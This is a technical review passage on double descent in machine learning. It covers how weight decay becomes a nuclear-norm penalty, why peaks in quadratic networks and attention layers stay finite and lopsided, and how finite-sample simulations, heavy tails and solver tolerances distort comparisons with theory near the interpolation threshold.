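Liu and colleagues argue that a finite interpolating solution makes double descent clearly visible. This cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the four models they study has such a solution, yet PC-Hazard has a distinct second descent. They attribute the difference to how evenly the training loss flattens as the weights grow, but they describe this as a conceptual framework and do not prove it. In support, they cite Kini and Thrampoulidis as saying that the logistic loss has a sharper peak than the square loss and almost no second descent. However,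 the curves in Kini and Thrampoulidis show a sharper peak for the square loss.

The choice of measure may account for part of the pattern. All four test losses penalise confident mistakes, so they can rise just because the outputs grow. This clearly happened in DeepSurv, whose loss depends only on differences between subjects' risk scores. Its training loss fell towards zero, although the true risk scores would have given a loss of about 6.6, and its outputs grew much larger than the true scores. A measure based only on how the model ranks subjects by risk would be unaffected by this growth, as the error rate is in classification. Liu and colleagues did not report such a measure, so their curves do not show whether the wider networks rank subjects worse or are only more overconfident.

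## Quadratic networks and attention layers: a finite, lopsided peak

In all the models so far, the prediction is linear in the penalised parameters. Most neural networks multiply weights by one another, so ordinary weight decay amounts to a different penalty on their product. This changes which exact fit training selects. In quadratic networks and some attention layers, the product also cannot take every value, and this restriction can keep the peak finite.

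### From weight decay to the nuclear norm

Suppose a model multiplies an input by two weights in turn, so that its effective coefficient is θ = aw, and weight decay penalises a² + w². For a coefficient of 6, the penalty is 37 when a = 6 and w = 1, but only 12 when a = w = √6. The smallest penalty for a given θ is 2|θ|. Weight decay on the factors is therefore equivalent to an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, which penalises the sum of their absolute values. Unlike a ridge penalty, it sets many coefficients exactly to zero. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* to study networks that treat every input this way.

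Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, study the matrix version. Their network has one hidden layer of m units that square their inputs:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ [(wₖ·x)² − ‖wₖ‖²]/d, with k running from 1 to m.

If the weight vectors wₖ are the rows of a matrix W, the output is f(x) = (xᵀSx − Tr S)/√d, which depends on W only through the d × d matrix S = WᵀW/√(md). S is positive semidefinite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are also its singular values. The sum of the squared weights is the trace of WᵀW, which equals √(md) times the sum of the singular values of S, or its nuclear norm. Weight decay on W is therefore exactly a nuclear-norm penalty on S.

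When m ≥ d, S can be any semidefinite matrix, and training W is equivalent to solving a convex problem in S. Erba and colleagues use this to show that all global minima have the same test error, however wide the network is. Adding hidden units beyond m = d therefore does not change the test error once the penalty is rescaled to match, and the peak appears only when the number of samples varies.

Boncoraglio and colleagues point out that a nuclear norm also arises when the two factors are different. If the model uses M = UVᵀ, the smallest value of (‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)/2 over all factorisations of M is the nuclear norm of M. The penalty therefore comes from the factorisation. M can be any matrix of suitable rank, and is constrained to be semidefinite only when the model uses the same weights for both factors.

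### The ℓ1 peak still diverges

A preference for sparse or low-rank solutions does not make the peak finite. *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error* (Mitra, 2019) compares ℓ1 and ridge penalties, in the limit of zero penalty, for linear regression where most of the true parameters are zero. With label noise, the test error under both penalties diverges as 1/|1 − γ| near γ = 1. At p = n only one exact fit exists, so both penalties lead to the same solution, and just above the threshold there is still little freedom to choose between exact fits.

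Further from the threshold, the minimum-ℓ1 and minimum-norm interpolators differ greatly. Without noise, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator recovers the true parameters exactly until γ passes a limit, which Mitra estimates for sparse problems as √(πk/2)·e^(k/2), where k is the number of samples per nonzero parameter. For k = 10, this limit is nearly 600 parameters per sample. The minimum-norm interpolator misses part of the signal as soon as γ exceeds 1.

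Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, prove how the error behaves in the overparameterised regime for Gaussian inputs with noise, when a fixed fraction of the parameters is nonzero. The error falls just above γ = 1. If the nonzero fraction is small enough, the error then rises, falls a second time, and finally approaches that of a model that ignores the data. Together with the descent below the threshold, where the ℓ1 solution is ordinary least squares, this makes three descents. In the same examples, the ridge-type interpolator has only one descent above the threshold.

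Sparsity therefore changes the shape of one side of the curve but does not remove the divergence. A finite peak in a quadratic network must have another cause, and the semidefinite constraint is the obvious candidate.

### The equations for a quadratic network

Erba and colleagues draw Gaussian inputs, label them with a target network of the same kind that has m* hidden units and a matrix S*, and add label noise of variance Δ. Training minimises the squared loss summed over the samples plus λ‖W‖². They let d grow while holding the sample ratio α = n/d² and the relative target width κ* = m*/d fixed. They measure half the excess test error, which equals ‖Ŝ − S*‖²/d, where Ŝ is the fitted matrix.

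Their theorem replaces the training problem with a much simpler one. Let

A = S* + δZ,

where Z is a symmetric random matrix with Gaussian entries, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill a semicircle-shaped density between −2 and 2. The fitted matrix behaves like A after subtracting a number b from every eigenvalue and replacing negative results by zero. The number δ measures how much noise the fit has absorbed, and b measures the effect of the penalty. Define

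J(δ, b) = the average of max(0, x − b)² over the eigenvalues x of A,

and let Q be the average squared eigenvalue of S*. For m = d, the unknowns δ and ε solve

- 4αδ − δ/ε = ∂J/∂δ,
- Q + Δ/2 + 2αδ² − δ²/ε = J − b ∂J/∂b,

with b = λε. Half the excess test error is then

2αδ² − Δ/2.

The proof covers positive λ. With more samples than the threshold, the minimum is unique, and Erba and colleagues set λ to zero directly. With fewer, many semidefinite matrices fit the data exactly, so they take λ to zero with b fixed, which selects the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They justify both limits heuristically.

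At the threshold b = 0 and ε becomes infinite, and the equations reduce to

- α = (1/4δ) ∂J/∂δ,
- Q + Δ/2 = J − (δ/2) ∂J/∂δ,

with J evaluated at b = 0. The second equation determines δ, and the first then gives the position of the threshold.

### Why the threshold depends on the target

Unlike in least squares, the threshold here also depends on the target and the noise. For the random targets that Erba and colleagues analyse in detail, with independent weights, the threshold in the limit of vanishing noise is

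α = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4 for κ* < 1, and α = 1/2 for κ* ≥ 1.

As the noise grows, the threshold falls to 1/4 for every target, the known limit for fitting random labels with a semidefinite matrix.

Counting free directions explains these values. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 independent entries. If S* has full rank and the noise is tiny, a small change in any entry leaves all eigenvalues positive, so the constraint has no effect and the model can match d²/2 labels. If S* has rank r = κ*d, changes that involve its r directions are still free, and there are about rd − r²/2 of them. In the remaining (d − r) × (d − r) block, all eigenvalues start at zero and can only increase, so the block counts for half its independent entries, or (d − r)²/4. The sum is d² times the formula above, which gives α = 0.34 for κ* = 0.2. With random labels no direction is free, so the whole matrix counts for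 half its independent entries, or d²/4.

Erba and colleagues find that, without label noise, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm recovers the target at a smaller α than the interpolation threshold. For very narrow targets this takes only 3m*d samples, while more than one matrix fits the data exactly until n = d²/4. This resembles exact recovery by the ℓ1 interpolator above γ = 1.

### Why the peak is finite

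Erba and colleagues note that δ is finite at the threshold, and that their equations therefore predict the height of the peak. They do not discuss the reason, but rewriting the second threshold equation makes it visible. Split A into a positive part A₊ and a negative part A₋, both semidefinite, with A = A₊ − A₋. The equation then becomes

Tr(S*A₋)/d = Δ/2.

The left side is zero at δ = 0. As δ grows, A acquires larger negative eigenvalues, and because S* has a positive trace, the left side rises without limit. Some finite δ therefore solves the equation at any noise level. Without the semidefinite constraint, J would be Q + δ² and the condition would reduce to Δ/2 = 0. No finite δ would satisfy this when the labels are noisy, which is the divergence of least squares.

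The same result follows from the geometry. When α is below 1/4, some nonzero semidefinite matrices produce an output of zero on every training sample. Adding any multiple of such a matrix to an exact fit gives another exact fit, so exact fits can be arbitrarily large. Above 1/4 no such matrix exists, and the exact fits form a bounded set. A target with positive trace puts the threshold above 1/4, so the last remaining exact fit is finite. In least squares, the directions that have no effect on the training outputs disappear at the threshold itself, p = n, so nothing bounds the solution there.

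It follows that the peak must become very tall when noise dominates, since the threshold then approaches 1/4. For large Δ, expanding J gives

δ ≈ 3π(Δ + Q)/(8s), with a height of about δ²/2 + Q/2,

where s is the average eigenvalue of S*. For the random targets of Erba and colleagues s = √κ*, so the leading term is 0.69Δ²/κ*. The height grows with the square of the noise variance, and narrow targets have taller peaks.

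This expansion is not in their paper, so it needs checking. The simplest target is the identity matrix, S* = I, which gives Q = s = 1. The target network then computes (‖x‖² − d)/√d, a rescaled squared length of the input, and the threshold equations involve only integrals over the semicircle. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on this table's scale.

| Δ | Exact height | Expansion | Leading term alone |
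|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 69 |

The expansion is accurate when Δ is well above Q, but not at the noise level of 0.5 that Erba and colleagues plot. Even at Δ = 10, the leading term alone is a sixth too low.

At the other extreme, a peak can remain even when the labels are almost noiseless. For the identity target, Tr(S*A₋) stays at zero until δ reaches 1/2, where A first has negative eigenvalues. The constraint has no effect until the error is large enough to make eigenvalues negative. As Δ goes to zero, the height therefore tends to 1/4 instead of zero, although the peak becomes ever narrower. For a low-rank target, many eigenvalues are zero from the start, and the height does go to zero with the noise.

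### The two sides of the peak

The identity target also lets us calculate the whole curve. The next table gives half the excess test error for Δ = 0.5 as λ goes to zero. The last column is for ordinary minimum-norm least squares with d²/2 parameters, which drops the semidefinite constraint and selects the symmetric matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries.

| α = n/d² | Semidefinite fit | Least squares |
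|---|---|---|
| 0.147 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.250 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.353 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.372 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| 0.381 | 1.32 | 1.04 |
| 0.382 (threshold) | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| 0.398 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| 0.437 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| 0.500 | 0.86 | ∞ |
| 0.614 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 0.757 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The constraint moves the peak from α = 1/2 to α = 0.382 and makes it finite. It continues to affect the fit up to α = 1. From there, all eigenvalues of the unconstrained fit are positive, so the two columns agree. To the left of the peak, the constrained fit is slightly worse because the target has full rank and so lacks the low-rank structure that the nuclear norm promotes.

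The peak is also lopsided. The error drops from 1.52 to 1.07 as α moves 0.01 to the left of the threshold, but is still 1.11 at a distance of 0.055 to the right. Expanding the equations around the threshold shows that the asymmetry persists arbitrarily close to it. On the left, the error falls below its maximum in proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold, so the curve has a vertical tangent, while on the right it falls in proportion to the distance itself, so the slope is finite.

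This asymmetry comes from how training chooses a solution. Just before the threshold, the exact fits form a small set whose diameter shrinks as the square root of the distance to the threshold. Weight decay selects the one with the smallest trace, which lies at the edge of the set and is less affected by noise than the others. Even slightly more freedom than an exact fit requires therefore lowers the error considerably. Past the threshold, no exact fit exists, and the solution is the unique matrix with the smallest training loss, which changes smoothly with α.

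Weight decay rounds the tip of the peak and moves the maximum to larger α. In the identity example with m = d, λ = 0.0001 lowers the peak from 1.52 to 1.44 and moves it to α = 0.386. With λ = 0.01, the peak is about 1.0, near α = 0.41. At the threshold, a small λ lowers the error by an amount proportional to λ^(1/3), so even weak weight decay has a visible effect.

Erba and colleagues write that a "cusp" develops in the test error as λ decreases, and the term is strictly correct in the limit. They do not comment on the cusp's symmetry or derive the slopes given here, which follow from their equations.

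### Targets with a few strong directions

Far from the threshold, the two sides differ in another way. Defilippis and colleagues study quadratic networks whose targets have eigenvalues √d·i^(−a), with i = 1, 2, … and a > 1/2. A few strong directions then carry most of the signal. With label noise and weak weight decay, they find that the error scales as

- (d/n)^(1 − 1/(2a)) + (n/d²)^(2/5) for d ≪ n ≪ d²,
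- d²/n for n ≫ d².

The first term on the upper line comes from target directions that the model has not yet learned, and the second comes from noise it has fitted. For a = 0.75, the sum is smallest near n = d^1.55. Beyond that, adding data makes the predictions worse until n is of order d².

In least squares without a penalty, the noise term rises in proportion to n far before the threshold and falls as 1/n far after it. In the quadratic network, the noise term also falls as 1/n, but it rises only as n^(2/5).

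The exponent 2/5 comes from the edge of the semicircle. When n ≪ d², the penalty removes all of the noise except the eigenvalues in a thin strip at the top of the semicircle. Let t be the width of this strip in units of δ. The density near the edge rises as a square root, and as a result the first equation makes α proportional to t^(5/2). The fitted noise contributes about Δt/7 to half the excess error, or

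(Δ/7)(15πα/4)^(2/5).

At α = 0.001 this is about 0.024Δ, compared with 0.001Δ for least squares. Noise adds less error under least squares because it is spread over all d²/2 parameters, whereas a low-rank fit concentrates it in about 1.5 per cent of the eigenvalues. The left side of the peak is flat because noise already adds substantial error far from the threshold. For diagonal networks with an ℓ1 penalty, the noise term rises even more slowly, as −1/log(n/d), because the Gaussian noise has a thin tail instead of a sharp edge.

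These powers describe the curve only far from the peak. On logarithmic axes, the noise term rises slowly over most of the overparameterised range and steepens towards a vertical tangent only just before the threshold. A power law fitted to one part of the curve would misrepresent the other.

For these targets, Defilippis and colleagues find that the peak's height grows as λ^(−2/3) when λ becomes small, faster than the λ^(−1/2) of ridge regression. This is consistent with the finite height above because the average eigenvalue of such a target tends to zero as d grows, so the threshold tends to 1/4 and nothing bounds the exact fits. At finite d with a > 1, the average eigenvalue is of order 1/√d, so the large-noise formula would limit the height to order Δ²d, and the growth would stop once λ falls below about d^(−3/2).

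The theory applies when n is proportional to d² and λ is fixed. All of these rates depend on Defilippis and colleagues' conjecture that its equations remain accurate when n, d and λ vary independently. Their simulations support this.

### The attention layer

The model of Boncoraglio and colleagues takes T tokens as input, each a Gaussian vector with d coordinates. For every pair of tokens a and b, it computes a score proportional to xₐᵀWWᵀx_b and subtracts the average score over the training set. A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The model uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, where a full attention layer uses two different matrices, so the product WWᵀ is again semidefinite. The target has the same form with a matrix S₀, plus Gaussian noise on the scores before the softmax. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sets of outputs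 plus λ‖W‖², and the reported test error includes the noise in the test labels.

Each sample provides T(T + 1)/2 different scores. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged, so only

T(T + 1)/2 − 1

of them constrain the fit. This number is 2 for two tokens, 5 for three and 14 for five. Boncoraglio and colleagues show that, up to the threshold and as λ goes to zero, the equations are those of the quadratic network with α multiplied by this number. An exact fit has to reproduce the target's noisy scores up to a constant, so the shape of the softmax does not matter. The threshold is therefore the quadratic one divided by the same number. For two tokens it lies between 1/8 for pure noise and 1/4 for a full-rank target with vanishing noise.

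With strong weight decay, the test error falls steadily as samples are added. As the weight decay λ decreases, a peak appears near the threshold. Boncoraglio and colleagues say this peak has an "oddly asymmetric shape" and contrast it with the usual cusp, but they do not explain the asymmetry. They plot the peak for two tokens, a target of rank d/2 and Δ = 0.5.

The theory is also least secure around the interpolation threshold. Its main result is a claim with a sketched proof, and it holds only under a stability condition, which Boncoraglio and colleagues checked numerically in the cases they plot. As λ decreases, the margin by which the condition holds narrows around the threshold, where they report that their numerical solver performs poorly.

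For targets with power-law eigenvalues, they derive the same powers as in the quadratic network, 2/5 before the threshold and −1 after it. Their appendix also gives equations for the peak, but these contain no λ and so cannot show how the peak's height depends on weight decay. Definitions earlier in the same appendix imply that λ should appear when they substitute for the inverse curvature of the loss.

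### What could make the attention peak asymmetric

The choice between exact fits should make this peak lopsided even without a softmax. The equations to the left of the threshold are those of the quadratic network, so the amount of absorbed noise again has a square-root singularity at the threshold. The test error is a smooth function of that noise and of the overlap with the target, so it should also have a vertical tangent there as λ goes to zero. The curve has no such tangent on the right if the loss is approximately quadratic near the exact fit. This prediction is an inference from the published equations, and the tip is rounded in the plots, where λ is positive.

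The same mechanism operates in the earlier quadratic model, whose peak an overlapping group of researchers called a cusp. The two descriptions therefore do not establish that the peaks have different causes. A finite, sharp peak can be both a cusp and asymmetric, and the later comparison may be with the least-squares peak, whose sides nearly match.

The semidefinite constraint affects the asymmetry less directly. It keeps the fitted matrix finite and moves the threshold away from the least-squares value, so the error peaks at a sharp tip whose two slopes can differ. If the error diverged, the growing noise term would be much larger than any finite difference between the sides. But the constraint applies on both sides of the threshold, so it can explain the asymmetry only together with the change in how training selects a solution.

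The softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error of one sample cannot exceed 2T. The attention peak would therefore be finite even if the fitted matrix diverged, and its finite height is not evidence that the constraint is responsible. The bounded output also compresses the top of a tall peak on both sides.

The activation function also affects the fitted matrix, but only past the threshold. The equivalence with the quadratic network ends there because training has to balance errors on different samples against one another, and an error in a score matters much less where the softmax is nearly saturated.

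For power-law targets, Boncoraglio and colleagues calculate that the error with fewer samples than the threshold (left of the peak) approaches a constant at least as high as the constant on the right. This comparison leaves out terms that vanish with more data. Averaging over noise inside a softmax flattens the outputs, so the best predictor uses smaller scores than the target does. An exact fit reproduces the noisy scores and learns the target at full scale, whereas training with more samples than the threshold can find the smaller scale. This difference raises the error on the left relative to the right. A quadratic network with linear outputs lacks this source of asymmetry.

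The published curves do not show how much each effect contributes. Plotting ‖Ŝ − S₀‖²/d instead of the output error would remove the compression by the softmax. Training the same layer with linear outputs would also remove the difference in scale and the uneven weighting of errors. Any remaining asymmetry would then have to come from the choice between exact fits and the semidefinite constraint.

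Using separate query and key matrices would test the effect of the constraint. Boncoraglio and colleagues do not expect this to change the behaviour considerably, but that is doubtful for the peak. Weight decay would still give a nuclear norm penalty, but the product of the two matrices could have any sign, so the argument for a finite fitted matrix would no longer apply. The peak would then probably diverge with linear outputs, as the ℓ1 peak does, and with a softmax only the bounded outputs would keep it finite.

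## Simulations compared with theory near the peak

Simulations could show how much each of these effects contributes to the shape of the attention peak, but they are hardest to compare with theory near an interpolation threshold. Researchers usually fit the model to many random training sets of the same size, average the test errors and plot the averages on top of the theoretical curve. The curve describes fully trained models on infinitely large samples. Close to the threshold, the finite sample size, training time and number of runs all distort the averages.

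### Exact averages for finite samples

For Gaussian features we can calculate how large the effect of sample size is. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features*, derive the average test error of least squares for any n and p. With independent features of variance 1, the noise term is

- σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,
- infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1,
- σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

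For p ≥ n, the noise term is the average of σ² Σᵢ 1/hᵢ², where hᵢ is again the length of the part of input i at right angles to the other inputs. With Gaussian features, hᵢ² has the same distribution as a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. The average of 1/hᵢ² is 1/(p − n − 1) if this sum has at least three terms. With one or two terms, the sum is near zero often enough to make the average infinite.

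The table compares the exact averages with the proportional limit for p = 50 and σ² = 1.

| n | Exact average | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 48 | 48 | 24 |
| 49 | ∞ | 49 |
| 50 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 51 | ∞ | 50 |
| 52 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1 |

For a gap g = |p − n|, the exact average exceeds the limit by a fraction 1/(g − 1), whatever the value of n. The limit is therefore accurate to one per cent only when the gap is at least about 100, which at γ = 0.99 requires about 10,000 samples.

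The height of a simulated peak also depends on the order in which features enter the model. Features outside the model act as label noise, so their squared coefficients add to σ² in these formulas. Belkin and colleagues plot an example with 40 samples, 100 features, a total signal strength of 1 and label noise of 0.04. If features enter in random order, the test error at p = 38 is 25.7, mostly because of the missing features. In their other example, the j-th largest squared coefficient is proportional to 1/j² and the most useful features enter first, so the error at p = 38 is only 1.9.

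### Heavy tails at the threshold

The infinite averages do not depend on Gaussian features. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, prove that, for fixed n and p, the probability that the noise term exceeds a large value x falls as

x^(−(g+1)/2).

The derivation is for independent features with a bounded density that is positive near zero. Large errors arise when one row or column of the data matrix is very close to a linear combination of the others. The space at right angles to the others has g + 1 dimensions, where g is the difference between the numbers of rows and columns, so the probability of coming within a small distance a is proportional to a^(g+1). The error grows as 1/a², so the probability of an error larger than t falls as t^(−(g+1)/2) for large t.

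The exponent determines whether an average over K runs settles down, as standard results on heavy-tailed sums show.

| Gap g | Tail exponent | Average | Variance | Behaviour of an average over K runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | infinite | infinite | grows in proportion to K |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | grows as log K |
| 2 | 3/2 | finite | infinite | error shrinks as K^(−1/3) |
| 3 | 2 | finite | infinite | error shrinks slightly more slowly than K^(−1/2) |
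| 4 or more | 5/2 or more | finite | finite | error shrinks as K^(−1/2) |

Error bars based on the standard deviation are therefore meaningless for gaps of three or less, although any simulation will produce them.

At n = p = 50, averages over simulation runs are unstable. For a large square Gaussian matrix, n times the smallest squared singular value is below t with probability 1 − exp(−t/2 − √t). The direction with the smallest singular value therefore adds more than about 170σ² to the test error in half of all training sets, 5,000σ² in 10% of them and 500,000σ² in 1%. In a ten-run experiment, the largest of these contributions alone raises the average by more than about 1,100σ² half the time and 45,000σ² a tenth of the time. Two repeats of the same ten-run simulation could easily give peaks that differ by a factor of ten.

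The median test error across runs is more stable than the average, but it describes a typical run, whereas the theorems are about the average. At p = n the median grows in proportion to n, so a plot of medians shows a tall but finite peak where the average is infinite.

Zhu and Lu checked the exponents on small matrices with six columns and 6, 7, 9 or 11 rows, drawing 200,000 matrices of each size. For Gaussian entries, the fitted exponents were 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, compared with predictions of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The last fit is the worst because even 200,000 draws contain few extreme values when the tail is steep. In the most extreme draws, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly all of the error, as the proof implies. Results were similar for Laplace and uniform entries.

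They also prove a result for large samples at a fixed γ other than 1. The probability that the error exceeds its limit by any fixed amount is roughly

exp(−½|1 − γ| n ln n).

The leading rate doesn't depend on the size of the excess, because one eigenvalue shrinking to order 1/n is enough to produce any fixed excess. Above the threshold, choosing a different exact linear fit can't make such failures rarer at this leading rate, because every exact fit reproduces the label errors.

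This fragility matters only very close to the threshold. At n = 1,000 and γ = 0.96, the gap g is 40 and the tail exponent is 20.5, so a simulation will almost never produce an extreme value. Ordinary scatter is a bigger problem at this gap. The noise error is spread over about g directions, so if every run draws new label errors, the relative standard deviation of a single run is about √(2/g), or 22 per cent. An average over ten runs is still uncertain by 7 per cent.

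### How a penalty restores stable averages

A ridge penalty removes the heavy tail because no direction can contribute more than σ²/(4nλ) to the noise term. The total cannot exceed σ²/(4λ) for any training inputs, even at γ = 1. Zhu and Lu prove that, for a fixed λ and γ other than 1, the probability of exceeding the limit by a fixed amount falls at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some constant c > 0. With the penalty, the error rises noticeably only if a whole group of eigenvalues moves, which is much less likely than the collapse of one.

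Sample size still matters when the penalty is small. At γ = 1, about 2n√λ/π eigenvalues lie below λ, and the formula for the height of the peak assumes that many do. For n = 50 and λ = 0.0001, the expected number is 0.3, so most runs have no eigenvalue that small and a minority of runs determines the average. For n = 10,000 at the same λ, the expected number is 64, and the formula is reliable.

The scatter at the threshold also depends on n√λ. When λ is small and each run has new label errors, the relative standard deviation of one run is about 1/√(2n√λ). At λ = 0.01, this is about a third for n = 50 but only 2 per cent for n = 10,000. Simulations of a weakly regularised peak therefore need larger samples as the penalty decreases. Adding runs reduces the scatter but leaves the finite-size error unchanged.

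Early stopping, which acts much like a ridge penalty, also makes the average at γ = 1 finite.

### What the published comparisons test

The table compares simulations with theory for three of the models discussed above. The size is the number of samples for linear regression and the input or token dimension d for the other two. Each penalty is in the units of its source paper.

| Model | Source | Size | Runs | Penalty | Result near the peak |
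|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Li and Goldenfeld | 1,000 | 10 | none | good fit, but no points from γ = 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Linear regression | Li and Goldenfeld | 10,000 | 50 | 0.002 to 0.01 | height fits well, position less certain |
| Quadratic network | Erba and colleagues | 50, 100 and 300 | 16 | 0.02 | good fit to a curve with a rounded tip |
| Attention layer | Boncoraglio and colleagues | 100 | 64 | 0.01 | good fit, but the curve has no peak |

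In Li and Goldenfeld's unpenalised simulation, the points nearest the threshold are at γ = 0.96 and 1.04, where the theoretical test error is about 25 times the label noise. The plotted theory curve rises to infinity between them, but they simulated no points there. The agreement between simulation and theory supports the 1/|1 − γ| law on both sides of the threshold, within an uncertainty of several per cent from using ten runs.

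Two smaller errors nearly cancel at these points. For a gap of 40, the exact average is 2.6 per cent above the proportional limit, but finite training time lowers the measured error. The models were trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with a random half of the samples in each update. According to the paper's own scaling function, the noise error at γ = 0.96 has then reached 98 per cent of its final value. At γ = 0.99 the same training would have reached only 44 per cent, and at γ = 1 the error would have been about 47σ² instead of infinite. A point closer to the threshold would therefore have fallen well below the curve because training was too short, even if the theory were accurate.

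To measure the peak, they ran simulations with a penalty, using 10,000 samples, eleven values of γ from 0.95 to 1.05 and nine penalties λ from 0.002 to 0.01, with 50 runs for each combination. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, to the averages for each penalty and took its maximum. The peak height agreed with the predicted λ^(−1/2) law. But the penalties span only a factor of five, and over this range the exact formula for the total test error has an average exponent of −0.47, partly because the total includes the noise in the test labels. The data therefore support the exact formula more directly than the limiting power law.

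The evidence for the position of the peak is weaker. Theory predicts a shift to the left of 0.002 to 0.01, which is no more than one step of the simulation grid. The curve is also flat near its top. At γ = 1 the noise term is only 0.03 to 0.13 per cent below its maximum, whereas each 50-run average has an uncertainty of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent if the runs draw new label errors. A smooth curve fitted to all eleven points can still locate the maximum, but a spline that passes through every point would follow the scatter.

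The error bars in Li and Goldenfeld's plots are about 32 times too small. They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the 50 runs. The standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty of the result, but they divided it by the square root of the number of resamples, 1,000. With this procedure, more resampling would shrink the bars further without any new data. Although the plots overstate its precision, the reported shift is in the right direction and grows linearly with the penalty, as the theory predicts.

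Erba and colleagues simulated quadratic networks with noisy labels in two ways. At d = 50 and d = 100 they solved the equivalent convex problem for the matrix S, and at d = 300 they trained the network's weights directly with L-BFGS, which uses approximate curvature to converge faster. Both sets of results agreed well with the theory at λ = 0.02. The two methods have different numerical weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that training reaches the predicted minimum.

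However, this comparison does not test the cusp, because the curves for vanishing weight decay, where the cusp appears, come from the equations alone. A size of d = 50 would also be too small to resolve it. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, not d²/2, which can move the threshold by about 1/(2d) in α, or 0.01 at d = 50. In the example with the identity target, most of the steep drop to the left of the peak occurs within that distance.

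The attention simulation is even less informative about the peak. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained layers of rank 0.75d and d with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and their results agree with the theory. However, their penalty was too strong for a peak to appear, so the agreement supports the theory in general without confirming the shape of the peak.

### Distortions that affect one side more than the other

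Averaging over runs can blur a sharp threshold because the threshold varies between training sets. For classification with coin-flip labels, Cover's theorem gives the exact spread. With 1,000 samples, the probability that the data are separable rises from about 2.5 per cent at p = 469 to 97.5 per cent at p = 531. Simulated averages in this range mix models from both sides of the threshold, which rounds off a kink in the error rate even if the curve is sharp in the limit of infinite size.

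If logistic regression is trained to full convergence, its test loss is infinite for every separable training set whose boundary misclassifies some new inputs. The exact average over training sets is therefore infinite even at model sizes where separable sets are extremely rare. A simulation gives a finite average at those sizes because it contains no separable set or because training stopped early. Reporting the fraction of separable training sets at each size would make the simulated curves much easier to interpret.

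Some training choices raise the test error mainly on one side of the threshold. In linear regression, random starting weights add error above the threshold, as described earlier. Random mini-batches with a finite learning rate add error mainly below it, where individual samples still have nonzero errors when training settles, so the choice of samples keeps moving the weights. This movement stops above the threshold because the model fits every sample exactly. Starting the weights at zero and using all samples in every update avoids both effects.

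In linear regression, stopping training early affects both sides of the peak. It also rounds the tip, which can hide a difference in slope between the two sides. If doubling the training time changes the maximum test error, the measured peak depends on the training schedule as well as the model.

### When the theory curve is itself a numerical result

The theoretical curve has an explicit formula for isotropic ridge regression. For quadratic networks and attention layers, researchers have to solve the equations for the curve numerically, which is also hardest near the threshold.

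Erba and colleagues solve their equations by repeated updates, sometimes taking as little as one per cent of each full step to keep the procedure stable. They stop when successive values differ by less than a set tolerance, which is at most 10⁻⁴. With such short steps, a change of 10⁻⁴ can correspond to a full step of 10⁻², so the stopping rule does not guarantee an error below 10⁻⁴. They start each calculation from the solution at the previous value of α, which is faster but can carry an error along the curve.

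The derivatives are another possible source of error. Erba and colleagues estimate them from differences over a step of 10⁻⁸, which can turn an error of 10⁻¹⁰ in an integral into an error of 0.01 in its derivative. None of this shows that their curves are wrong, and the curves agree with their simulations at λ = 0.02. They have published their code, so others can repeat the calculation with stricter settings.

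A better check is to solve the simpler threshold equations for vanishing weight decay directly. The solution gives the position and height of the peak's tip, where the curves from both sides should meet.

The attention equations need this check more, because the solver of Boncoraglio and colleagues has trouble converging near the threshold. A poorly converged solution could also give a misleading value for their stability condition. The equations for the quadratic network provide an independent solution for one side of the peak, up to the threshold and for vanishing weight decay.

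### A simulation that would test the asymmetry

The quadratic network with the identity target is a good first test because its limiting curve is already known. For Δ = 0.5 and vanishing weight decay, half the excess test error peaks at 1.52 when α = 0.382. The table shows how far it falls below this maximum on each side of the peak.

| Distance from the threshold in α | Fall on the left | Fall on the right | Ratio |
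|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.9 |

The ratio keeps growing towards the threshold because the left side has a vertical tangent and the right side does not. It would be close to 1 near the tip of a symmetric cusp, and would approach a constant if the two sides had different but finite slopes. Measuring the ratio at several distances is therefore more informative than judging the shape by eye.

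The smallest distance, 0.001, is too small to measure at practical sizes. At d = 400 the threshold is at about 61,000 samples, and a distance of 0.001 corresponds to only 160 samples. If the threshold varies by roughly √n samples, as it does in Cover's problem up to a constant, it would vary by about 250. Distances of 0.01 and 0.04 correspond to 1,600 and 6,400 samples, which should be measurable. Repeating the experiment at d = 100, 200 and 400 would show whether the ratios approach the predicted values as d increases.

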